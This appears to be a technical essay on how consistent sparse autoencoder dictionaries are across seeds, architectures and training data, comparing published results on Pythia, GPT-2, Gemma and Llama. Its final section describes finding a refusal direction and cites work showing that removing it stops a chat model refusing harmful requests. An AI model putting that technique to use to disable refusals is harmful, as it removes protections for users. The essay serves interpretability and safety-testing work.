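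Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this difference. They trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth feedforward layer, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

### Pairing the latents

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order. Shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes, as long as each encoder row moves with its decoder direction. Latent 17 in one dictionary therefore needn't correspond to latent 17 in another, and any comparison has to begin by pairing up the latents.

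Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. If one dictionary has decoder directions $d_i$ and the other has $d'_j$, the algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine similarity,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}).$$

An example shows why this can differ from matching every latent to its nearest neighbour. Suppose one dictionary has latents $a_1$ and $a_2$, the other has $b_1$ and $b_2$, and their cosine similarities are as follows.

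| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The nearest neighbour of both $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $b_1$, which leaves $b_2$ without a partner. If $a_1$ is paired with $b_1$, $a_2$ must go with $b_2$, and the average is 0.50. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ raises the average to about 0.83, so the Hungarian algorithm returns that pairing. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods usually gave similar results.

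They paired the latents once by decoder direction and once by encoder row. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. That threshold, an angle of about 45 degrees, is far above chance in this layer's 768 dimensions, where even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.15.

### How many latents come back

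Only 42 percent of the latents in the Pythia dictionary had a counterpart in the one trained from another seed. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for nine in all. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are too few to show where the share would level off. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only about a tenth of latents in GPT-2 were unstable, but their test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions.

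Keeping only the groups that a second seed confirmed would discard more than half of the Pythia dictionary. Many of the discarded latents would be hard to interpret anyway, since latents that reappeared under more seeds had better labels on average. But some unmatched latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent fires. It was paired with a latent that had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label describing single characters or short strings inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for the contrast between the two labels' scores, so it isn't typical.

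Two legal texts with such citations share this latent under one seed. Under the other seed they may still share a latent, perhaps a broader one for legal citations, but a test result recorded under "country names in Supreme Court citations" would have no obvious match in the new dictionary. One-to-one matching also can't detect whether several unmatched latents together cover the same few dimensions in both dictionaries.

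Mathematically, the dictionaries disagree because the SAE's loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose say they might have expected these solutions to share more latents. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

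### What makes the overlap larger or smaller

The overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew. This counts against the idea that larger dictionaries approach one true list of features, because dictionaries approaching the same list should become more alike. Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, but it also reduced the overlap between seeds, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Anyone choosing $k$, the number of active latents, has to trade one problem against the other.

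On GPT-2, SAEs with a penalty on the sum of strengths shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. This fits *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which had earlier found that ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 learned similar directions from different seeds.

Paulo and Belrose also warn that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which they learned from the team at Google DeepMind. Balagansky and colleagues had matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers and found good agreement. But if latent 17, for example, starts with the same random direction in both SAEs, the two versions may stay similar simply because training didn't move them far. Agreement among these SAEs is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has the features.

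### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) accept that dictionaries often disagree but think researchers have given up on agreement too soon. They argue that agreement between runs should be a standard test of an SAE. If the same latents reappear across runs, researchers can reuse labels instead of writing new ones each time, and others can check their findings. Methods that change a model's behaviour by adjusting a latent also assume that the latent is more than an accident of one run.

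Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions paired by the Hungarian algorithm. It was 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B.

An average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of the latents are shared. If every pair has a similarity of 0.80, all of them pass a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs have 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is the same but only half pass. The average does set a lower limit, however. If just 30 percent of pairs passed, even perfect matches among them would give an average below

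$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79.$$

If decoder directions were the only test, one pair of dictionaries couldn't have both an average of 0.80 and a 30 percent share. Paulo and Belrose also compare encoder rows, which lowers their share, but most of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the SAEs themselves.

| | Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent | Song and colleagues' 0.80 |
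|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B |
| Activations | feedforward network | residual stream |
| Dictionary size | about 131,000 | 16,384 on Pythia-160M |
| Measure | share of latents that pass a threshold | average similarity of all pairs |

Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, this was $k=20$, the lowest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that small dictionaries and few active latents, like these, increase overlap. The agreement of 0.80 is therefore good evidence of what careful choices can achieve on small models, but a poor guide to how far to trust a large dictionary trained for another purpose.

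Even in these favourable conditions, about 17 percent of the Pythia pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues had a language model label the latents in each pair and rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs in the band just below. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the drop suggests that poorly matched latents usually represent different things.

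The two papers disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues measured an average consistency of 0.47 for standard ReLU SAEs, far below the TopK result. They note that the ReLU dictionary had more latents that rarely fired, and these matched poorly. The ReLU SAEs did best at the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. Since the papers used different models, layers and measures, neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new model.

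### When agreement is possible in principle

Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct activations perfectly with at most $k$ active latents. If no two different combinations of $k$ or fewer latents produce the same activation, a suitable set of examples determines the dictionary except for the order and scale of its latents. Two such dictionaries trained on those examples from different seeds could therefore differ only in those two ways.

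The conditions are demanding. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, and for a dictionary of $n$ latents the theorem uses

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16,384 latents and $k=20$, that is about $10^{133}$, while the SAEs on Pythia-160M saw $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. It shows that a list longer than the number of dimensions can still be the only solution, so disagreement between seeds isn't inevitable.

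Experiments on artificial data suggest why it happens anyway. Song and colleagues built activations from 16 known directions and trained a TopK SAE with exactly 16 latents on them. The SAE's directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97. They then varied the ratio of latents to true directions.

| True directions | Latents | Similarity to true directions | Similarity between seeds |
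|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 directions, the SAE found the true directions but had 80 latents left over, which differed between seeds. The two columns aren't quite comparable in this case, because the match with the true directions counts only the best 80 latents, while the match between seeds counts all 160. With 80 latents for 800 directions, each run had to leave out most of the directions or blend them.

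Two seeds can therefore disagree because the dictionary is too large or because it is too small. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so an analyst can't tell from the disagreement alone whether to make the dictionary larger or smaller.

### Whether matched latents fire on the same inputs

All these comparisons use directions, which can match even when firing sets don't, as Suvorikova and colleagues proved. A dictionary of four directions in a plane gives a simple example:

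$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=(0.6,0.8),\quad d_4=(0.8,-0.6).$$

The activation $(1.4, 0.2)$ equals both $1.4\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$ and $d_3 + d_4$. Two SAEs with this same dictionary could each rebuild it exactly with two active latents, one using $d_1$ and $d_2$ and the other using $d_3$ and $d_4$. They would then put the input in different groups, even though their directions are identical.

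Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a more general version in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They show that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder can be replaced by another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. Song and colleagues' theorem assumes a condition that rules out such dictionaries, but real SAEs may not meet it.

Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=40$ on Pythia-160M. The average similarity between paired directions was 0.81, close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues had reported. But the Jaccard index of the firing patterns was only 0.40, so roughly 23 of the 40 latents active on each input had their partner active in the other dictionary.

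Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds, and counted a latent as stable if both other dictionaries contained a direction with similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. For stable latents at $k=64$ and $k=128$, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens. The second-best match had a median correlation of 0.03 or less, so the matched latents were evidently specific counterparts and not just nearby directions.

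The two results are compatible. Lim and colleagues looked only at latents that had already passed the test for directions, while Nelson and colleagues averaged over all pairs, including poor matches. A correlation also depends mostly on the tokens where a latent fires strongly, whereas the Jaccard index gives weak and strong activations equal weight. An analyst who groups inputs by whether a latent is active at all should expect less agreement than the correlation of 0.90 suggests. Nelson and colleagues also used their model's last layer, and Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap in last layers.

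### Latents in crowded regions

The share of stable latents in the study by Lim and colleagues depended heavily on $k$.

| Active latents per token, $k$ | Stable latents |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64 percent |
| 128 | 56 percent |
| 256 | 3 percent |

At $k=256$, only about 16 percent of the active latents were stable, so the roughly 69 percent that never fired don't explain the collapse. The layer has just 512 dimensions, so a description that uses 256 latents at once is hardly sparse.

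Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. One possible sign is how often a latent fires. In the Pythia-160M dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequent had 0.96. This makes testing harder, because a test set is most likely to miss rare kinds of input.

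In Pythia-70M, however, frequency predicted stability only weakly. Crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82 percent of the time but more frequent only 61 percent of the time. A classifier that combined six such measurements reached 87 percent.

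Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would be forced to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more room for choice. Crowded latents do not seem to pass the test just because some direction is always close by. When Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded regions but breaks any real correspondence, no pair reached 0.7. Matched latents also fired together more reliably in the most crowded tenth (correlation 0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87).

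Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to cover. Feature splitting could also cause crowding, since it tends to produce latents with similar directions. If it does so here, some of the groups that reappear most reliably would be narrow. Lim and colleagues add that all their SAEs saw the training text in the same order, which probably makes matching easier. A new run with reshuffled text might agree less.

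### Making runs agree

When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities instead of rebuilding its activations, different seeds gave quite different directions. Different seeds agreed again when the training also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals. Many dictionaries can evidently produce the same outputs, so a loss based only on outputs leaves the choice of groups more open than the usual loss does.

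Another approach is to restrict which directions an SAE may learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every direction to lie in the convex hull of a set of real activations, which is the set of their weighted averages with no negative weights. In the earlier example with the points $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.8,0.6)$ and $C=(0,1)$, the convex hull is the triangle between them. An SAE could learn the standard axes, which pass through $A$ and $C$, but not the turned axis along $(1,-1)$, because no point in the triangle lies in that direction.

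Fel and colleagues compared five dictionary learning methods on four vision models. Small changes to the training data could change an ordinary SAE's dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The convex-hull restriction reduced the instability, and one can add it to a TopK or JumpReLU SAE without other design changes. Song and colleagues caution that such a restriction may limit what the dictionary can represent.

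Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, instead give the latents a fixed order. Their method takes the Matryoshka idea to its limit, with a nested dictionary for every possible length. If $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first $\ell$, the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_\ell\rVert^2,$$

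where the weights $p_\ell$ add up to 1. The first latent contributes to every term and the last latent to only one, so it pays to put the most widely useful latent first. Swapping two latents changes the loss, whereas in an ordinary SAE it makes no difference.

The test used artificial data with 100 known directions and ten seeds. The average similarity between seeds was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for ordinary ones. Similarity to the true directions showed a larger gap, at 0.81 for ordered SAEs and 0.48 for ordinary ones. The ordinary SAEs were more similar to one another than to the true directions, which is a reason not to assume that SAEs are correct because they agree across seeds.

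The results on language models were mixed. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE's latents came in a similar order across seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. But order doesn't affect which inputs a latent groups together, while direction does. Over the first 1,024 latents, the ordered SAE's directions agreed better between seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen nested sizes, but over the first 2,048 they agreed less well. Over the whole dictionary of 4,096, they agreed less well than those of either Matryoshka design in the comparison.

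Another test, on Pythia-70M, illustrates the problem with Gemma Scope. Two ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on different text had their latents in almost the same order, and their directions had an average similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because training hardly moved the later latents from their starting positions.

Nelson and colleagues come closest to improving agreement about the inputs themselves. They let latents take negative values and keep the $k$ values that are largest in magnitude. A TopK SAE often needs two latents for opposite directions, but one signed latent can represent both. On Pythia-160M, this change raised the Jaccard index of the firing patterns from 0.40 to 0.63, with a slightly larger reconstruction error. On a vision model, the index barely changed. Two inputs can also share a signed latent but activate it with opposite signs, and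 an analyst would have to put them in separate groups.

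## Different latents, same subspace: 96 GPT-2 dictionaries and the days of the week

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still span the same subspace, which is the set of points you can reach by adding positive or negative multiples of given directions. In a plane, for example, two pairs of axes can point in quite different directions, but you can reach every point with either pair. If training with a new seed mostly changes the directions within a subspace, an analyst could group inputs by subspace instead of by latent, and the groups would survive retraining.

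Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such subspaces in 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, and all were trained on the same billion tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2. In this main setting, 52 percent of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 91 of the other 95 dictionaries, and 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most four. Relatively few fell in the middle of the range.

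These percentages vary. A second comparison in the same paper gives 45 and 8 percent for nominally the same setting. In GPT-2, 22 percent of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3 percent at layer 10. In one layer of Pythia-160M, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6 to 47 percent.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent, or roughly 1,300 latents. The stable share was still rising slowly.

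### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents fire on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, and stable ones on 0.44 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones when they measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the damaged reconstruction. The unstable latents they removed fired about 1.6 times as often in total, yet removing the stable ones worsened the predictions and reduced the share of variance that the SAE explained far more.

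However, both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires on one token in 500 could be essential on those tokens and hardly affect either average. This matters to someone testing for rare failures.

The automatic labels also differed. A typical unstable latent fired on words that start with "wr", while a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents whose labels predicted their firing well, "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88 percent of the time from the labels alone. So the groups that disappear under a new seed mostly consist of words with similar spellings.

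### The subspace of the unstable latents

To see how many dimensions a set of latents covers, Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder directions into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the directions extend along each of the set's main axes. The effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

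The effective rank of a set of directions is 3 if they extend equally along three axes and not at all along the others. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, or 0.59 to 0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while stable latents had an effective rank of about 620, or about 0.80 of the dimensions.

They next tested whether the subspace was the same under different seeds. They took the $r$ main axes of the unstable latents in one dictionary and measured how much of the unstable latents in another dictionary lay in the space those axes span:

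$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\, X^{(s)}\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ contains the unstable directions from seed $s$, and $P^{(a)}(r)$ keeps only the part of each direction that lies along the $r$ main axes from seed $a$. The axes from one dictionary captured almost as much of a second dictionary's unstable directions as the second dictionary's own axes did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one dictionary worked about equally well on another.

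These results count against the simple explanation that unstable latents never moved far from their random starting directions. Random directions should spread over at least as many dimensions as the stable latents do, and a classifier would have nothing to learn about them that carried over to another seed. The explanation is worth considering because *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that, in an SAE with 2,048 latents for Pythia-160M, the trained decoder directions still had an average similarity of 0.895 to their random starts.

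However, the subspace covers around three-fifths of the layer's dimensions, which makes it far too large to be useful for grouping inputs. At the rates above, an average token activates about three unstable latents, so a group of all inputs that use this subspace would contain most text. A useful grouping would need smaller subspaces within it that also reappear, and the analysis doesn't identify any. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent comes from a choice of directions within a shared subspace.

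### A hundred features, twenty of them in a plane

They did show with artificial data that this can happen. They chose 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1, so on average 1.6 of the eight came from the plane. They then trained TopK SAEs on these activations, using several seeds.

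The plane is difficult because two of its features can add up to a multiple of a third. Suppose its 20 directions are evenly spaced, 18 degrees apart. The sum of the features at 0 and 36 degrees points exactly along the feature at 18 degrees, with length 1.90. An SAE can therefore reconstruct that sum with a single latent for the 18-degree feature, even though that feature isn't present, and use another active latent elsewhere. Many different sets of directions in the plane can work about equally well. Sums of generic directions rarely line up with another feature in this way.

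The 80 generic features reappeared under nearly every seed, and the learned directions matched the true ones almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but their latents covered subspaces that were clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Rotating directions within a plane can't fully explain such a low rate. If four directions are evenly spaced in a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, which passes the paper's usual threshold of 0.7. Either some seeds covered only part of the plane, or many of the learned latents pointed partly out of it. Two sets of directions can more easily fail to match in a subspace with more dimensions, so this explanation may fit GPT-2 better than it fits the plane.

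The individual features were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted the other latents' contributions. They sorted the remainders into 20 clusters, whose centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. This required knowing that there were 20 features, and nobody knows the number for a language model. Reconstruction also didn't improve when they held the corrected directions fixed and retrained the encoder.

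### Stability and accuracy in different types of SAE

The unstable share also depends on the type of SAE. These results are for the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every dictionary. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
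| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents, which agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2, but it left about 50% more variance unexplained than the TopK SAE with 64 active latents. More stable SAEs aren't always less accurate, however. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents was less sparse than the TopK SAE with 80, but it explained as much variance, and its share of unstable latents was a third as large.

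This table compares directions only. In CLIP at least, a model that relates images to text, that choice didn't change which types of SAE agreed most between seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) got the same ranking whether it paired latents by direction or by how strongly they fired on 50,000 images.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to increase stability without changing the loss. They pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its average labelling score was slightly higher (0.850 versus 0.818). During training, some of the latents moved towards directions that seldom appear with other seeds, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction. An analyst with enough compute for several training runs could use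 such a dictionary and keep grouping inputs by latent, but it would still provide little information about the inputs that the discarded latents described.

### Concepts that lie on curves

A network might have subspaces that SAEs can divide in many ways partly because some concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, sets of prompts that differed mainly in one variable, such as temperature, date or colour. They found that the activations at layer 19 formed smooth shapes, which they call manifolds. Days of the week lay around a circle and years along a helix.

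These shapes affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation step by step from the average position of one day to that of the next, the model's probabilities for the day names also changed smoothly.

They distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents $S$ rebuilds every point $x$ on the curve to within some error $\varepsilon$:

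$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The group can contain no more latents than the curve's subspace has dimensions. For a circle the limit is two, because a circle is a one-dimensional curve but it lies in a plane. The latents then work like coordinates, and their strengths show where on the circle an input lies.

In tiling, each latent covers only part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering if the parts barely overlap, as when every day has its own latent. They call it dilution if many latents with overlapping parts are active at once and no small group covers the whole curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives an example from Llama's temperature curve, where a latent labelled as cold weather fires at one end and another labelled as extreme heat fires at the other.

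### Tuesday and Wednesday

The weekday circle shows how much this can change the groups. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 and Wednesday at about 103. An SAE has four latents for the circle, 90 degrees apart, and each day activates only the closest one. With one seed, the latents point at 75, 165, 255 and 345 degrees. With another, all four are rotated by 45 degrees.

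A third dictionary captures the circle with two latents, one along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical. It adds the constant $(-1,-1)$ to every reconstruction, so the latents have strengths $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$ for a day at angle $\theta$. Both strengths are positive for all seven days.

| Dictionary | Days that share a latent |
|---|---|
| First tiling | Tuesday and Wednesday; Thursday and Friday; Sunday and Monday; Saturday alone |
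| Second tiling | Monday and Tuesday; Wednesday and Thursday; Saturday and Sunday; Friday alone |
| Capture | all seven |

If a model has passed a test on Tuesday, the result extends to Wednesday under the first tiling, to Monday under the second, and to the whole week under capture. Both tilings have an average squared error of 0.18, so training would hardly favour one over the other. The usual test for reappearance wouldn't reveal the difference either. Each latent in one tiling is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other, a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so all four pass the threshold of 0.7 even though matched latents share at most one day.

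Capture reconstructs the days exactly, but its groups don't show which days are alike. That information is in the latents' strengths, which are 1.62 and 1.78 for Tuesday and 0.78 and 1.97 for Wednesday. An analyst who records only which latents are active would lose it.

### What the dictionaries for Llama do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their account on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Each activation combined four of the shapes, and each SAE had 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. They shattered the shapes when fewer could be active and diluted them when many more could. The number of active latents can therefore determine whether two points on the same curve share all, some or none of their latents.

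Bhalla and colleagues then examined SAEs of five types for Llama, keeping those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. None of the types achieved compact capture. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape needed, which is a sign of dilution.

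Years gave the clearest example. Most of the SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for a particular last digit, which fired once every ten years. The year 1987 therefore shares a last-digit latent with 1997 and a decade latent with 1988. Both similarities are real, but the list of active latents doesn't show that 1988 is much closer in time to 1987.

The SAEs were more similar in the shapes they represented than in their individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues found a weak match when they compared the dictionaries' decoder directions, and only a slightly better one when they compared activations on random text. On inputs from a single manifold, such as the days of the week, the match was strong. This is good evidence that different dictionaries can preserve the same arrangement of inputs, although the researchers had to know beforehand which inputs belonged to the manifold.

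### Grouping inputs by subspace or curve

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret groups of latents together. If we applied this to inputs, we would compare two texts by their positions in a subspace or along a curve instead of by the latents they activate.

The advantage is that positions in the subspace don't depend on how a dictionary divides it. In the weekday example, Tuesday is 0.87 from Wednesday, 1.56 from Thursday and 1.95 from Friday. These distances come from the activations, so users of both dictionaries can check them. Comparing inputs within the subspace also specifies the respect in which they are close, which comparing whole activations does not. Tuesday and Wednesday are close as days of the week, even if one text is a recipe and the other a court ruling.

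To get groups from distances, however, the analyst has to decide how close two days must be to count as alike. A limit of 0.9 puts each day with its two neighbours, while a limit of 1.6 adds the next two. The limit is a choice, as the width of a tile is, but it is explicit and doesn't change with the seed.

Finding the right latents to combine is harder. Similar directions are a poor guide, because latents that tile a circle can point at right angles or in opposite directions, as they do in both tilings of the week. Bhalla and colleagues instead record each latent as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

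$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly coupled latents, regardless of sign. Ignoring the sign makes sense for a tiled circle, where the latents for different days exclude one another.

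The method found known curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and one nobody was looking for, for measurement error in scientific texts. But the comparison that favoured it over similarity of direction used only nine latents from three concepts. Measuring how often one latent fires when another does is simpler and separated the concepts about equally well. An analyst also has to choose the clustering algorithm and the number of dimensions for each group. The search on Llama used a single SAE, so it doesn't show whether a different seed would give the same groups. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround until someone designs a method that looks for curves directly.

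Dictionaries trained from different seeds may not share a subspace. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Four of its latents fired mainly where a protein binds zinc. A fifth fired on the amino acid histidine within a short sequence found in a family of enzymes called kinases. Databases of known proteins supported these descriptions, but all five latents were poorly matched in dictionaries from other seeds, with average similarities of 0.21 to 0.41.

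Jedryszek and Crook tested whether the five latents reappeared as different directions in a shared subspace. The latents' average subspace stability was only 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detected particular amino acids. Five latents and one way of grouping them are too few to rule out the idea, but it would have been most useful in a case like this. The result also shows that an unstable latent can pick out a meaningful group, even if most unstable latents in GPT-2 concerned spelling.

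Merging latents could also discard groups of inputs that do reappear in other dictionaries. Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in the same dictionary tend to be the ones that reappear. Clustering directions to find subspaces might merge those latents first, even if each has its own reproducible set of inputs. It may therefore be better to keep stable latents separate and group by subspace mainly for latents that don't reappear.

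One latent can also be matched to several without using subspaces. Suvorikova and colleagues compare when latents fire, and let each latent in one dictionary divide its weight among several in the other. If a latent has split into two that each account for half of its squared activation, its activation similarity to each is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and in the simplest case the method assigns half its weight to each. The split weights show that a broad group has become two narrower ones, but the analyst still has to choose a similarity measure and how widely the weight can spread.

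Overlap between firing sets also needs a baseline, especially for latents that fire as rarely as the unstable ones in GPT-2. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared rare latents with random firing sets of the same size and found that rarity alone often produced a very low Jaccard index. So a low overlap between two rare latents is weaker evidence of disagreement than the same overlap between common ones.

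Even when every dictionary preserves a curve, distance along it may not predict the behaviour being studied. On the evenly spaced circle, Friday is as close to Saturday as Tuesday is to Wednesday. If a model that schedules office meetings handles Tuesday correctly, it will probably handle Wednesday correctly too, but its success on Friday is much weaker evidence about Saturday, because the right answer may change at the weekend. The analyst still needs to test the model on both weekdays and weekends.

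## Dictionaries trained on different text: refusal and harmful prompts

Most of the comparisons so far kept the training text fixed, but it can also vary. Inputs that are rare in an SAE's training text have little effect on its loss. Many public SAEs were trained on web text. Harmful requests, which matter to people who test chat models for safety, are probably much rarer in web text than in chatbot conversations.

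Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using The Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. Each did somewhat better on the kind of text it was trained on.

| Training text | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained |
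|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% |

### One latent against 32

These averages suggest a modest difference, but the two dictionaries differed much more in how they represented refusal. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations can stop it from refusing harmful requests. To find this direction in Qwen, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. They then did the same with each SAE's reconstructions. The decoder's constant cancels, which leaves

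$$\hat r = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\, d_i.$$

The weight on each decoder direction $d_i$ is the difference between that latent's average strength on harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers kept only the latents with the largest weights and adjusted those weights to match the true refusal direction as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to match that direction better than one latent from the chat dictionary.

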